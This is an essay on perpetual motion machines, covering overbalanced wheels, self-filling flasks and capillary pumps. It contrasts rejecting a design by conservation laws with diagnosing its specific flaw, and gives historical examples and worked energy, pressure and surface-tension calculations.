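# Knowing that a machine or an argument must fail without finding the flaw

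## Perpetual motion machines and two ways to reject one

A perpetual motion machine is a device that would do useful work forever without using up any energy. In *The Museum of Unworkable Devices*, an online collection of failed designs, Donald Simanek traces the idea to India in 748, when the astronomer Lalla described a wheel that would turn itself as mercury moved along its curved spokes. Inventors have redrawn that wheel many times since, and none of their versions has worked. Physicists today reject new designs with near certainty, often without saying which part is at fault.

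Suppose a reader has a drawing of such a wheel. Hinged weights hang around the rim and swing outwards on the descending side, where they pull harder on the axle. The reader doubts that the wheel would turn for long, but checks it part by part and cannot find a mistake. A physicist reads only the caption, which describes a wheel that saws wood all day with nothing to drive it, and says the wheel will not work, though she has not looked for the mistake.

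Her verdict is a *rejection by principle*. She concludes that the design fails because its result conflicts with something better established, without examining its steps. The reader wanted a *diagnosis*, which identifies the part or step that fails and shows why. A physics lesson usually supplies both at once, so people easily confuse them. But a person can have either without the other, and can reach the right verdict with the wrong diagnosis.

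### Two kinds of machine and two laws

Physicists don't object to every kind of perpetual motion. As Simanek points out, an undisturbed atom keeps going without loss, and a wheel free of all friction would spin forever without breaking any fundamental law. But the wheel could not run a saw, because any work it did on the saw would slow it down. In *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, the physicist Richard Feynman gives the condition that separates a perpetual motion machine from mere motion. The machine must return to exactly its original state, with no outside help, and leave a weight higher than it was at the start. That weight can then drive something else, and the machine is ready to lift another.

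The first law of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, is that energy is conserved. It can change form and move from place to place, but the total stays constant. A perpetual motion machine of the first kind would break this law by delivering work in repeated cycles without an energy supply. Some inventors claim something that sounds more modest, an "over-unity" machine that puts out more energy than it takes in. Simanek answers that the owner could feed part of the output back to the input and disconnect the supply, and the machine would then run without an energy supply. He finds it suspicious that inventors resist doing this.

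A perpetual motion machine of the second kind would turn heat from surroundings at one temperature wholly into work, cycle after cycle. An example would be a ship whose engine takes in seawater, draws heat out of it to drive the propeller, and drops the chilled water astern. The first law allows this, because the sea holds an immense amount of heat, but the second law does not. Heat flows by itself only from hotter things to colder ones, and an engine working in cycles can get work out of heat only if it passes part of that heat on to something colder. The ship's engine would fail because it has nothing colder than the sea to pass heat to.

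The physicist Max Planck stated the second law as a limit on engines, in a passage that Museo Galileo's *Vorlesungen über Thermodynamik*, an exhibition page on his textbook, quotes. No engine can run through a complete cycle whose only effects are to lift a weight and cool a store of heat. Gas in a cylinder can absorb heat, push a piston and turn all of that heat into work once without breaking this law, because the gas ends up filling a larger space. That expansion is an additional effect, and the cycle isn't complete until the gas is compressed again, which takes work.

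### The closed box

With the two laws in hand, the physicist can give her reasons without unfolding the drawing again. Anorlunda, in *Why We Don’t Discuss Perpetual Motion Machines (PMM)*, sets out the method for the website Physics Forums, which bans the subject. Imagine the machine inside a closed box that nobody can see into. The walls of the box are the *system boundary*, the line across which one counts the energy that enters and leaves. Whatever the box contains, the count must satisfy

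energy in = energy out + losses + change in stored energy,

where the losses are mostly heat from friction that escapes through the walls.

The last term covers the objection that the box might contain a battery. A battery would run the machine for a while, but a box that delivers 100 watts and takes in nothing must draw down its store by at least 100 joules every second. If the battery holds one kilowatt-hour, which is 3.6 million joules, the machine stops after ten hours at the latest. Stored energy cannot help a machine that really works in cycles, because every part is back where it began at the end of each cycle, so the change in stored energy is zero. With no energy coming in either, the output and the losses must add up to zero, and since neither can be negative, both are zero. The machine does no work, and if it has any friction it cannot keep turning. This calculation does not use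 the drawing of the machine at any point; as Anorlunda puts it, "What is in the box doesn't matter."

We can use the same reasoning to calculate what a machine will do. Feynman considers machines that lift three pounds by lowering a one-pound weight one foot, and he starts with an ideal one that runs equally well backwards. Suppose a rival machine lifted the three pounds higher than the ideal one does. An operator could run the rival forwards, collect work by letting the three pounds sink to the ideal machine's height, then run the ideal machine backwards to return both weights to where they started. The work would have come from nothing. So if perpetual motion is impossible, no rival can beat the ideal machine, and a similar argument shows that the ideal lift is a third of a foot, or four inches. We can therefore tell, without studying the levers, that anyone who claims a lift of five inches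 from some elaborate system of levers has made a mistake.

The count is reliable only if the boundary is drawn in the right place. In his 1964 lectures, *The Character of Physical Law*, Feynman describes a mother who leaves her child with 28 indestructible blocks and counts them at the end of each day. One day she finds 27, and the missing block is outside the window. Another day she finds 25, and the child won't let her open the toy box. She knows that the empty box weighs 16 ounces and each block weighs three, so she weighs the box. If it weighs 25 ounces, she knows without opening it that the three missing blocks are inside. She can account for all the blocks on both days only because she thought to check outside the window and in the box.

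John Lienhard, in the University of Houston's *Another Kind of Perpetual Motion*, mentions a toy bird that repeatedly dips its beak into a glass of water with no visible motor. The bird gets its energy from the room, because warm air evaporates the water it picks up, and this unbalances it for the next dip. When a machine seems to run on nothing, Lienhard advises asking where the energy comes from instead of tracing how the machine works. He thinks most inventors deceive themselves by accidentally hiding a creation of energy somewhere in the mechanism, where it is hard to find among the details. Asking about the energy source may therefore help a reader with a drawing of the machine more than a long inspection would.

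To apply the second law, a physicist tracks entropy, which Lienhard explains as a measure of how run-down the world is. The total entropy of everything the engine touches cannot fall. In Lienhard's example, an engine takes heat from solar-heated water at 160 degrees and loses heat to air at 60 degrees, and its designer hopes to get 20 kilowatts of electricity from every 30 kilowatts of heat. Heat carries entropy equal to its amount divided by the absolute temperature. If the degrees are Fahrenheit, the water is at about 344 kelvin and the air at about 289. The 30 kilowatts then remove about 87 watts per kelvin of entropy from the water, while the remaining 10 kilowatts add only about 35 to the air. Total entropy would fall, so the engine cannot work as designed. To prevent that fall, the engine must release at least 25 of its 30 kilowatts into the air, which leaves less than five for electricity.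 Lienhard gives a lower limit of under four, but either limit rules out 20 kilowatts, whatever the engine's internal design.

Simanek explains that this kind of argument works because conservation laws and the laws of thermodynamics allow predictions about a system "without analyzing all aspects of the mechanism", even when some of its details are unknown or hard to examine. Feynman compares this to chess. A bishop moves diagonally, so it never changes the colour of its square. A spectator who looks away for ten moves won't know how the bishop moved, but if it is still on the board, he can be sure it is on the same colour as before.

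Simanek also admits that the physicist's answer seems to a layperson like a hasty dismissal based on dogma, and that the laws' air of finality puts people off. The complaint deserves some sympathy. The layperson asked about a wheel, and a physicist who declined to look at it answered with a law he may be unable to check. He cannot tell from her manner whether she has done the calculation at the boundary or is rejecting the wheel because she dislikes inventors.

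### What a diagnosis adds

Simanek's museum exists largely to give such readers something better. He avoids appeals to thermodynamics and looks for the flaw in each design using school physics. One exhibit comes from John Phin's *Seven Follies of Science* (1906). A loop of rope hangs over a pulley, and one side passes upwards through a column of water, entering by a tight seal at the bottom. The water is supposed to buoy up the submerged rope while the other side hangs in air, so that the loop circulates for ever. Phin was sure that it would not, and he blamed friction in the bearing and at the seals, and the work of bending the rope.

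Simanek grants the inventor a perfect bearing, a perfectly flexible rope and a seal that neither leaks nor rubs, but the rope still does not move. Buoyancy arises because water presses harder on the underside of a body than on its top. A vertical rope that leaves the water at both ends has no underside in the water, so the water squeezes it from the sides without lifting it. Phin was right that the machine would fail but wrong about the reason.

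The difference is useful to the inventor. If friction were the trouble, he could spend years on better bearings. Simanek reports that inventors usually respond to failure this way, by deciding that the device needs a little more refinement or less friction. The closed-box argument already rules out every repair that keeps the promised result, but it does not show him what was wrong with his picture of the machine. The correct diagnosis does, and working it out for the rope also teaches where the lift on a submerged body comes from. Many students can recite the principle that this lift equals the weight of the displaced water, but far fewer know what causes it.

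A diagnosis can also persuade where a law does not. By Simanek's account, an inventor who hears that his machine conflicts with thermodynamics replies that physicists do not regard their laws as final truth and that his machine may be the exception. That reply is harder to make about an upward force missing from his own drawing. Even so, such persuasion has a poor record. Anorlunda reports from more than 15 years of exchanges on Physics Forums that the conversation tends to go well until the inventor gets the answer, then he decides that the physicists have misunderstood the device, or disappears. Simanek had some success urging inventors to build small models instead. He told an interviewer for *Power Play* that one talented machinist did so, found that his device of aluminium and magnets did not work, and posted it to him as a contribution to the museum.

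A physicist does not need a diagnosis to be certain that the machine fails. One of Simanek's correspondents noticed that his account of the rope covers only a vertical one. If the rope is tilted to 45 degrees, there is water beneath it that pushes it partly upwards, so the machine seems possible again. Simanek leaves the solution to his readers and warns that it may take calculus. A physicist who has not diagnosed the tilted version still has no more reason to expect it to run than the vertical one, because the loop still returns to its starting position after each circuit and no energy has crossed the boundary.

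David Jones, a British chemist who wrote under the name Daedalus, tested the same point on experts. From the early 1980s he exhibited wheels that turned for months in closed cases with no visible source of energy, and he invited visitors to explain them. He told everyone that the machines were fakes. He had filled them with parts meant only to mislead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Daedalus' perpetual-motion machine baits scientists in instructive ways*. One scientist convinced himself that some painted metal strips were solar cells that powered the wheel. Others settled on a theory and then overlooked the evidence against it. Virginia Mills, an archivist at the Royal Society in London, where one of the wheels went on display, reports in *Perpetual motion* (2018) hearing that only one person ever gave Jones the right answer.

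According to a passage from Simanek's museum, reproduced in swissmiss' *The Museum of Unworkable Devices* (2007), Jones found from the entries that many engineers thought he had really discovered perpetual motion, while many physicists proposed tricks that could not have worked. The physicists were still right that the wheel had a hidden energy supply, because their belief did not depend on finding it. The engineers relied on inspecting the wheel, and when they found no hidden supply, they wrongly concluded that there was none.

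Experts' quick rejections are not always reliable, as an example from Simanek's museum shows. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". He was as brisk as the physicist with the drawing, but he was wrong. Conservation of energy did not support him, because atomic nuclei store energy that a reactor can release. Simanek still thinks the scepticism was reasonable on the evidence of the time, and notes that the sceptics changed their minds when new evidence came in. But to an inventor in 1933, a refusal based on the first law would have sounded much the same as one based on Rutherford's sense of what was practicable.

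Rejecting a machine without finding its flaw can be knowledge or prejudice, and much depends on the evidence for the two laws. The distinction is harder to draw for arguments that a reader can neither accept nor refute, such as scenarios in which artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe and proposals for making it safe. Some of these look convincing at every step, and nobody has established a law for judging them that is comparable to the conservation of energy.

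## Overbalanced wheels

The wheel with swinging weights belongs to the oldest family of perpetual motion machines, the *overbalanced wheels*, in which shifting weights are supposed to make one side always pull harder than the other. The closed-box argument already rules them out, but gravity is simple enough that we can also follow a weight all the way round and see where the energy goes. This helps explain why so many people have looked at such a wheel and missed the flaw.

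### From mercury to mallets

The idea is older than Lalla's wheel of 748. *Perpetual Motion Machines and Their Design in Ancient India* (Sarma, 1992) traces it to a treatise that the Indian astronomer Brahmagupta completed in 628. Brahmagupta tells the reader to make a light wooden wheel with hollow spokes, half fill each spoke with mercury, seal it, and set the axle level on two supports. He says the mercury will run up some spokes and down others, and the wheel will turn forever. According to Sarma's earlier *Astronomical Instruments in Brahmagupta's Brahmasphutasiddhanta* (1987), he seems to have hoped to set the wheel's speed by the amount of mercury and use it as a clock. Lalla wanted to join the wheel to the axle of an armillary sphere, a model of the heavens, to keep the sphere turning.

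Around 1150 the mathematician Bhaskara curved the spokes slightly, all in the same direction. Simanek credits Lalla with the curved spokes, but Sarma, working from the Sanskrit texts, credits Bhaskara. According to Museo Galileo's *Perpetual overbalanced wheel with mercury*, the curve was supposed to make the mercury move more suddenly on the way down than on the way up, so that a series of spokes would give the wheel a series of pushes. In a translation quoted in Šolcová's *Perpetuum mobile I* (2017), Bhaskara says the wheel turns with great power because the mercury is closer to the axle on one side than on the other. Nearly every later inventor of such a wheel relied on some version of that argument.

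Bhaskara apparently never doubted that his wheels worked, though Šolcová supposes that he did not build one. He was more critical of another device, a sphere turned by a float that sank as water drained from a jar. Sarma reports that he called it rustic because somebody had to refill the jar every day. The refilling supplied the energy. Bhaskara saw that the sphere needed it, but he doesn't seem to have asked what would supply energy to the mercury in his wheels.

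The best-known European version is in the notebook of the French architect Villard de Honnecourt, which Museo Galileo's *Mechanical overbalanced wheel* dates mainly to between 1225 and 1235. Villard drew a wheel with seven mallets hinged to its rim. His caption says that skilled workmen have often tried to make a wheel turn by itself, and that it can be done with an uneven number of mallets or with quicksilver (mercury). Simanek also attributes to Villard the explanation that four mallets will always be on the falling side and only three on the rising side, but this is not in the caption as translated by Willis, a nineteenth-century Cambridge professor. Willis offers it as a guess at the inventor's reasoning, in a commentary reprinted in *Perpetual Motion* (1916), whose compiler signed himself Percy Verance.

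The seven mallets always leave four on one side and three on the other, but the side with four alternates. With the hinges evenly spaced around the rim, the falling side has four of them for a fourteenth of a turn and three for the next fourteenth. Keeping four mallets on the falling side would require something to lift each one over the top early.

### Why the wheel looks as if it should turn

Later inventors had a much better case, based on the weights' distance from the axle instead of their number. The turning effect of a weight, its *torque*, is the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the axle, which is why a child can balance an adult on a seesaw by sitting farther out. A mass of 1 kg weighs 9.81 newtons, so it exerts a torque of 9.81 newton-metres at 1 metre from the axle and 5.89 at 0.6 metres. If we put one such mass at each distance, on opposite sides of a wheel, the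 torques differ by 3.92 newton-metres, and the wheel starts to turn when we let go. The inventors reasoned that if some mechanism kept every weight at 1 metre on the way down and at 0.6 metres on the way up, the imbalance would last forever and the wheel would keep turning.

Designs for overbalanced wheels relied on the law of the lever, an established principle of mechanics. According to Museo Galileo's *Perpetual wheel with articulated arms*, one early design, a wheel with folding arms, rests on the theory of the balance in a treatise attributed to Aristotle. Each time an arm folds, the wheel is supposed to lose its balance and turn until it reaches a new one, when the next arm is ready to fold. Verance reproduces a 1678 argument by an Italian named Capra for a wheel with eighteen counterweights. Capra wrote that the weights farther from the centre "weigh more", so they descend, the nearer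 ones rise, and the wheel revolves continually. He warned builders to balance the wheel perfectly before adding the weights, so that it would not be heavier on one side.

### One weight, once round

We can test the argument by following a single 1 kg mass through a full turn, ignoring friction. The mass gives the wheel 9.81 joules of energy for every metre it falls and takes the same amount back for every metre it rises. It descends at a radius of 1 metre, falling from 1 metre above the axle to 1 metre below, but ascends at a radius of 0.6 metres, rising only 1.2 metres.

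| Stage | Change in height | Energy given to the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Descent at 1 m from the axle | 2.0 m down | +19.62 J |
| Move inward at the bottom | 0.4 m up | −3.92 J |
| Ascent at 0.6 m from the axle | 1.2 m up | −11.77 J |
| Move outward at the top | 0.4 m up | −3.92 J |
| Full turn | none | 0 (apart from rounding) |

The inventor is right that the descent releases 7.85 joules more than the ascent requires. But moving the mass towards the axle at the bottom of the wheel raises it 0.4 metres, and moving it away from the axle at the top raises it another 0.4 metres. Together, these two lifts use up the whole 7.85 joules.

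An inventor can try to avoid the lifts by moving the mass only when it is level with the axle. It slides out from 0.6 metres to 1 metre on the falling side and back in on the rising side. A level slide on a frictionless arm takes no work. But the mass is now far out for the lower half of the circle and close in for the upper half, on both sides of the wheel. From the top it falls 0.6 metres to the height of the axle, slides out, and falls another metre to the bottom, which yields 15.70 joules. It then has to climb that metre again before it can slide in, and climb 0.6 metres more to reach the top. The climb takes 15.70 joules, so there is no surplus.

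A drawing of this wheel can still look convincing. Suppose it shows two masses on opposite sides of the wheel, just after both have slid. One is 1 metre out on the falling side and the other is 0.6 metres out on the rising side, so the wheel is out of balance by 3.92 newton-metres, exactly as the inventor says. Over the next quarter turn, the wheel gains 3.92 joules from the pair. But it loses the same amount over the following quarter turn, as the outer mass climbs and the inner one descends.

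### The proof for every wheel

We don't need to repeat this for every mechanism that an inventor might think of. Divide the path of a weight into very short steps. In each step the work that gravity does is the weight multiplied by the distance it drops, and any sideways movement adds nothing. When we add up the steps, the total is

work done by gravity = *mg*(*h*₁ − *h*₂),

where *m* is the mass, *g* is the strength of gravity (9.81 newtons per kilogram), and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights at the start and the end. The route between them does not appear in the formula. Gravitational energy therefore depends only on position, and a weight that returns to its starting point has received no net work from gravity, however it moved in between. A force with this property is a *conservative force*. If the wheel has a hundred weights, the total is a hundred zeros added together.

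The same reasoning applies to mercury. A particular drop may not return to its starting place, but after a full cycle the mercury as a whole fills the same places as before, so its average height has not changed. For a wheel with identical, evenly spaced weights, we can use a shorter cycle. Simanek borrows this shortcut from the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin (1548–1620), who considered a loop of evenly spaced balls hanging over two slopes. Once each ball has moved to the place of the next, the loop looks as it did at the start. Similarly, if Villard's wheel is turning steadily, each mallet takes the place of the next after a seventh of a turn, so gravity has done no net work.

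Extra machinery does not help. Levers and cords only pass energy from one part of the wheel to another, and a spring returns at most the energy that went into squeezing it. A fixed ramp can push a weight upwards, but it supplies no energy because it does not move, so the energy for the lift has to come out of the wheel's own motion. That leaves friction and impacts, which can only take energy away:

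energy of motion after a cycle = energy of motion before it − losses.

Simanek describes how these losses slow a wheel with hinged hammers. The wheel slows while a hammer is falling over and regains some speed when the hammer hits its peg, but it gains nothing overall, and each blow wastes some energy. A very hard push makes the hammers stand straight out, and the wheel then turns much more smoothly. Air drag and bearing friction still eventually stop it, as they would any spinning wheel.

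### Why inspection misses the loss

A drawing shows the torque at one moment, but the loss appears only over a complete cycle. In 1831 an anonymous inventor sent the *Mechanics' Magazine* a design for a wheel much like Villard's, which Verance also reprints. He begins his proof "From the position in which the wheel is at present", compares weights 1 and 2 on the right with weights 4 and 5 on the left, and concludes that the right side must go down. Weight 8 will then have fallen into the position that weight 1 held, he says, and the process will repeat. He doesn't work out what the wheel must do to bring weight 8 to the place from which it falls.

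A drawing can also leave out the part of the cycle that takes energy. Willis noticed that the upper mallet in Villard's picture has already fallen over, sooner than the mechanism would allow. A reader who starts from that picture sees a mallet already in a useful position and has no reason to wonder how it got there.

James Ferguson, a Scottish astronomer and lecturer on mechanics, tested people with a wheel of this sort in 1770. Its jointed spokes could fold on the rising side and straighten on the falling side. Each spoke carried a small weight that could slide in a frame. When a spoke came level on the falling side, its small weight dropped and pulled a cord over two pulleys, which straightened the spoke at the top. A weight that was falling anyway now seemed to supply the energy for the outward move at the top. Ferguson wrote that many people he showed the machine to declared that it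 would turn, but that anyone who built it would find it "only a mere balance". He left them to work out why. The wheel must first lift each small weight into position, which uses as much energy as the weight releases when it drops.

Other inventors recognized an obstacle in their designs and thought they had overcome it. Dixon Vallance of Lanarkshire announced in 1825 that he had achieved perpetual motion. His wheel used a chain running over two pulleys to lift heavy balls from the rim to the hub, but he did not say where the chain would get the energy to lift them. In 1886 the United States patent office granted Charles Schirrmeister of Brooklyn a patent for an apparatus "for increasing mechanical power", with weights that rolled inside hollow arms. Schirrmeister acknowledged that the weights below the axle would resist the motion, but he expected the wheel's momentum and a set of springs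 to overcome this, although the axle itself had to compress the springs.

The Victorian engineer Henry Dircks, whose histories of the subject Verance reworked, thought he saw a chain of such repairs in six sketches by Leonardo da Vinci. In one, the weights must slide up their levers at the bottom of the wheel so that they are closer to the axle as they rise, but nothing raises them. In the next, a trough of water seems meant to float them up, and Dircks asks how they are then supposed to sink. Another design has a weight on a long arm that could sink, but nothing to bring it up again. Leonardo left no detailed explanation of these sketches, so we cannot be sure that he drew them to solve each other's problems. But anyone who made these changes in turn would have moved the difficulty three times without reducing it.

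### An exchange with an inventor

In *Shell games*, the pseudonymous blogger tsvibt (2022) imagines a conversation in which an inventor makes such repairs on the spot. The post is mainly about proposals for making AI safe, but its example is a wheel with weighted bars. The title refers to the street game in which the ball is always under a different shell from the one the player lifts.

The questioner first asks what lifts the bars on the rising side. The inventor says the bars on the other side do, because they stick out farther and so exert more torque. The questioner asks what makes them stick out, and the inventor says the wheel's momentum carries them against a post that flips them over. The questioner points out that flipping the bars also lifts them, which takes energy from the wheel's motion.

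The inventor agrees and changes the design. He says the weights need not flip up, because the wheel could shift them straight sideways, which takes no energy. That is true, as the calculation for the level slide showed. But weights hung on pivots will fall back, so he locks them in place. He then needs a way to bring them in again, and proposes doing it at the bottom. The questioner replies that pushing a weight towards the axle there means pushing it up. The inventor says he meant the point where the slider is level again, but by then the wheel has already lifted the weight part of the way at the wide radius, against a strong torque. Finally he adds a ramp at the bottom to lift the weights, and the questioner observes that the ramp also pushes back on the wheel. tsvibt stops there with "And so on", and says the inventor can play "hide the torque and hide the work".

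Several of the inventor's answers are true. A weight farther out exerts more torque, sliding a weight along a level track takes no work against gravity, and a ramp can lift a weight. But he is describing a different wheel each time, and no single wheel has all the advantages he claims. The questioner also has the harder job, because he must find the particular fault in each new version, while the inventor only has to suggest another part. If the questioner gets tired or meets a mechanism he cannot follow, the inventor may take his silence as a concession.

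The full-cycle proof explains why this can go on for so long. Gravity always does zero net work over a full cycle, so a change that saves work in one stage must add an equal amount of work, or remove an equal gain, elsewhere. With a level slide, the inventor saved 7.85 joules of lifting, but the descent yielded 3.92 joules less and the ascent took 3.92 joules more. If he checks only the stage he repaired, he will honestly report that the problem has gone.

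One way to settle the argument is to build the wheel. Willis was surprised that people kept proposing these machines when "the slightest model" would show the failure even to someone who could not follow the mathematics. Verance suspected that most inventors did run this test, saw the wheel stop, and told almost nobody, so the published designs came largely from the overconfident or the dishonest. Someone who can't build a model can instead ask the inventor to choose one design and list the height of a single weight at every point of its circuit, including when it slides or flips. The total fall will always equal the total climb, because the weight ends at the height where it began.

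## Self-filling flasks and capillary pumps

Other inventors replaced the swinging weights with a liquid. Two of their devices, the self-filling flask and the capillary pump, look much alike in a drawing because each has a thin tube meant to carry liquid up from a vessel and empty it back in at the top. The flask's inventor expects the large body of liquid in the vessel to push the small amount in the tube over the rim. The capillary pump uses a tube narrow enough to draw the liquid up by itself. The two fail for different reasons, though popular accounts such as io9's *This perpetual beer machine is fake* and Make's *These 7 Machines May Just Convince You Perpetual Motion Is Possible* treat the flask as a capillary device. The capillary pump's flaw is harder to spot because a narrow tube does raise water.

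### The pint and the ounce

The flask is a goblet that tapers at the bottom into a thin tube, which curves up until it points back into the goblet's mouth. In *Mechanical Appliances and Novelties of Construction*, Gardner Hiscox (1927) gives the inventor's reasoning that a pint of water in the goblet must outweigh the ounce in the tube, and so would keep pushing the ounce round until the water dried up. When the inventor tried it, the water stood at the same level in the goblet and the tube.

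On a pair of scales he would have been right, because each pan carries the full weight of whatever is on it. The water in the tube does not carry the full weight of the water in the goblet. To see how much it does carry, we need the pressure, which is the force on each unit of area. A straight column of liquid with density ρ, height *h* and cross-section *A* weighs ρ*gAh*. It rests on an area *A*, so the pressure at its foot is

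*p* = ρ*gAh*/*A* = ρ*gh*.

A wide column of water presses no harder on each square centimetre than a thin one of the same height, because its greater weight is spread over a proportionally greater area. Water 10 centimetres deep exerts a pressure of 981 pascals at the bottom of a bathtub or a drinking straw. If the water stands 10 centimetres above the bend on both sides of the flask, a thin slice of water in the bend is pushed equally from each side and stays where it is. To hold the water in the tube at 15 centimetres, the water in the goblet would have to exert 1,472 pascals at the bend. The sloping walls of the goblet support the rest of the pint.

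Physicists call this the hydrostatic paradox. Simon Stevin, whose loop of balls helped explain the wheels, analysed it first. According to IMSS's *Apparatus for showing the hydrostatic paradox*, a Florentine museum's catalogue entry, Blaise Pascal demonstrated in a work of 1663 that the pressure on the bottom of a vessel depends on the height and density of the liquid, not on the vessel's shape. Kenyon College's *Pascal's Vases* describes a teaching apparatus with several tubes joined to one reservoir, in which the liquid rises to the same level in every tube.

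The inventor could also have asked what falls to supply the energy for lifting the water. If a gram of water leaves a spout five centimetres above the surface, the net effect is to raise a gram from the surface to the spout, and nothing else in the flask sinks.

### Flasks that seem to run

Water will pour from the tube for a moment if somebody starts it moving. In *Debunking Boyle’s self-flowing flask*, Provenzano (2026) measured how long. He taped two hoses together to make a siphon, let it drain a container that he kept full, and pulled the hoses apart while the water was running, which left one hose with its open end above the water surface. The jet lasted between 0.19 and 3.24 seconds, averaged over five trials for each arrangement. The longest time came from six metres of garden hose with its end three centimetres above the water. Raising the end to 50 centimetres cut the time to 0.37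 seconds, as we would expect if the water was using up its own motion to climb. Provenzano concludes that the many online videos of a steady, endless flow are fabricated.

One popular video uses beer. Make repeats the explanation that the flask works because the foam is less dense than the beer. This is a better argument than the one about the pint and the ounce, because density does appear in ρ*gh*. If the tube held foam half as dense as beer, 10 centimetres of beer would balance 20 centimetres of foam, which might be enough to clear the rim. A flask could in principle run this way for a short time, using energy from the gas that the brewer dissolved in the beer under pressure, and it would stop when the beer went flat. The flask in the video instead used a hidden pump, according to the fluid dynamics blog FYFD, which io9 quotes.

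The io9 article adds that the flask would run forever on a superfluid, a liquid with no viscosity. Provenzano thinks this very unlikely, because in theory turbulence can use up energy even without viscosity, though he admits the experimental evidence is limited. A simpler objection to a self-filling flask is that viscosity does not appear in ρ*gh*, so a superfluid at rest would stand at the same level on both sides, and nothing would start it flowing.

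### A tube that does raise water

If we dip a narrow glass tube into water, the water inside climbs above the level outside. Glass attracts water strongly enough to pull it up the wall, which leaves the surface hollow in the middle. Surface tension, the tendency of a liquid surface to shrink like a stretched skin, then pulls the rest of the water up. The climb ends when the pull around the edge of the surface equals the weight of the raised water. For a tube of radius *r*, the edge is 2π*r* long. If γ is the surface tension and θ is the angle at which the water meets the glass, then

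2π*r*γ cos θ = ρ*g*π*r*²*h*, so *h* = 2γ cos θ/(ρ*gr*).

For water on clean glass, θ is close to zero and γ is about 0.072 newtons per metre. A tube of radius 0.5 millimetres therefore raises water by

*h* = (2 × 0.072)/(1,000 × 9.81 × 0.0005) = 0.029 metres,

or about 29 millimetres. Anyone can check this with a ruler.

Suppose an inventor cuts the tube 15 millimetres above the water. He argues that since the water could have climbed to 29 millimetres, it must reach the cut with lift to spare. He concludes that it will spill over the edge and can turn a tiny waterwheel as it falls back.

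When he tries it, the water rises to the cut and stops. It would reach 29 millimetres only if there were glass that high for it to climb. The edge of the surface stays on the rim, and the hollow in the middle becomes shallower until it pulls just hard enough to support 15 millimetres of water. In the formula, *h* is now fixed at 15 millimetres, so cos θ falls from 1 to about 0.51. The surface meets the wall at about 59 degrees, and the hollow flattens from 0.5 millimetres deep to about 0.14. It would become flat only if the rim were level with the water outside. To spill, the water would have to bulge above the rim, and a surface that bulges upwards pushes the water down.

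The inventor's first step was true, but he applied it where one of its conditions no longer held. J. T. Desaguliers, an English experimenter who wrote about overbalanced wheels in 1721, made a similar complaint in a paper that Verance reprints. He said the inventors had mistaken one particular case of a theorem for the theorem itself. They knew that the farther of two equal weights on a balance goes down, and applied this to weights travelling round a wheel. With the tube, the particular case is the height that water reaches when the glass continues above it. The general rule concerns the pull of a curved surface, whose curve can change.

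This kind of error is easy to miss on inspection. A careful reader who doubts the first step will dip a tube in water, correctly measure a rise of 29 millimetres and become more confident in the whole argument, even though he hasn't tested what happens at the end of a shorter tube. He would do better to identify what the effect depends on and check that each condition still holds where the inventor uses it.

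### Why a bent tube does not drip

The inventor may reply that a straight tube gives the water nowhere to fall, and bend the top over so that it opens downwards. Suppose the bent tube is full of water and its open end is 15 millimetres above the water in the vessel. Pressure in still water decreases with height and is atmospheric at the surface in the vessel, so at the open end it is 147 pascals below atmospheric. A hanging drop bulges outwards, and its surface squeezes the water inside like the skin of a balloon, so the pressure in a drop must be above atmospheric. The water at the open end therefore cannot form a drop. Its surface curves inwards, and the tube would draw in a drop placed there by hand.

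If the inventor lowers the open end below the water level in the vessel, the pressure there rises above atmospheric and the tube can drip. But the device is then an ordinary siphon, and somebody must carry the water back up. Similarly, a paper towel draped over the rim of a glass can empty it into a lower bowl but cannot return the water.

According to FYFD, as quoted by io9, surface tension would hold the liquid in a droplet at the end of the tube. FYFD is right that the device would fail, but no droplet would form there. An inventor who believed this explanation might widen the outlet to help the droplet fall.

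A friend of the English physician James Jurin used a tube of that sort. Jurin described it to the Royal Society in a 1720 account, which Verance reprints. The tube was an upside-down U with a long, narrow leg standing in water and a shorter, wider leg ending in the air above the water. The friend reasoned that a wide tube can support only a short column of water. Once he had filled the whole tube, any water beyond that in the wide leg would run out, and the atmosphere would push more water up the narrow leg to replace it.

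Jurin had a low opinion of such schemes, but he wrote of this one that he "could not see why it should not succeed". When he tried it, the water ran the wrong way, up the wide leg and over the top, and left the narrow leg full.

The air pushed inwards because the water at the open end was below atmospheric pressure. The water's surface can curve sharply enough in a narrow opening to resist the air, but it resists less in a wide one, so the friend had made it easier for the air to get in. Jurin also found that the water did not move unless the difference in length between the legs exceeded the height to which the wide leg could raise water, which is the point at which the air overcomes the curved surface. The failed trial led him to look for what holds water up in such tubes.

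Sir William Congreve, an English inventor of military rockets, tried to avoid the problem at the outlet by squeezing the water out. Verance takes the description from an 1827 article in *The Atlas*. A belt of sponge ran round three rollers set in a triangle. Its lowest part sat in water, and a chain of weights ran along the outside. On the vertical side the chain hung clear of the sponge, which drew water up about an inch above the surface. On the sloping side the chain pressed on the sponge and squeezed it dry. According to the article, a belt a foot thick and six feet wide would hold 30 pounds of extra water on the vertical side, enough to keep that side going down.

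The article's writer argued that the squeezing used no energy, because every piece of chain falls as far as it rises. The chain does fall as far as it rises, so it supplies no energy over a full circuit, and the energy for squeezing must come from the motion of the belt. Forcing water out of a sponge takes at least as much energy as the sponge released when it soaked the water up. The writer also claimed that such a machine already existed in nature, with capillary attraction lifting water to mountain springs. But rain feeds those springs, and the sun's heat lifts the water that falls as rain.

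### Papin's dispute with a French inventor

Robert Boyle's connection with the flask is doubtful. A widely copied caption to a picture of it, *Boyle'sSelfFlowingFlask.png* (2006), says the flask was named in honor of Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher. It also says that Denis Papin discussed the flask in the *Philosophical Transactions* for 1685 and that the mathematician Johann Bernoulli accepted it. The article in *The Atlas*, published 136 years after Boyle's death, credited him with a capillary scheme but gave no source.

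The caption also gives no source for Bernoulli's acceptance of the flask. *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (Jenkins, 2013) reports that Bernoulli defended a different machine, a wheel that Johann Bessler exhibited with its workings covered. William Kenrick, in a 1770 lecture quoted by Verance, also listed Bernoulli among those who thought perpetual motion practicable. These reports may explain how his name became attached to the flask, but they are not evidence that he accepted it.

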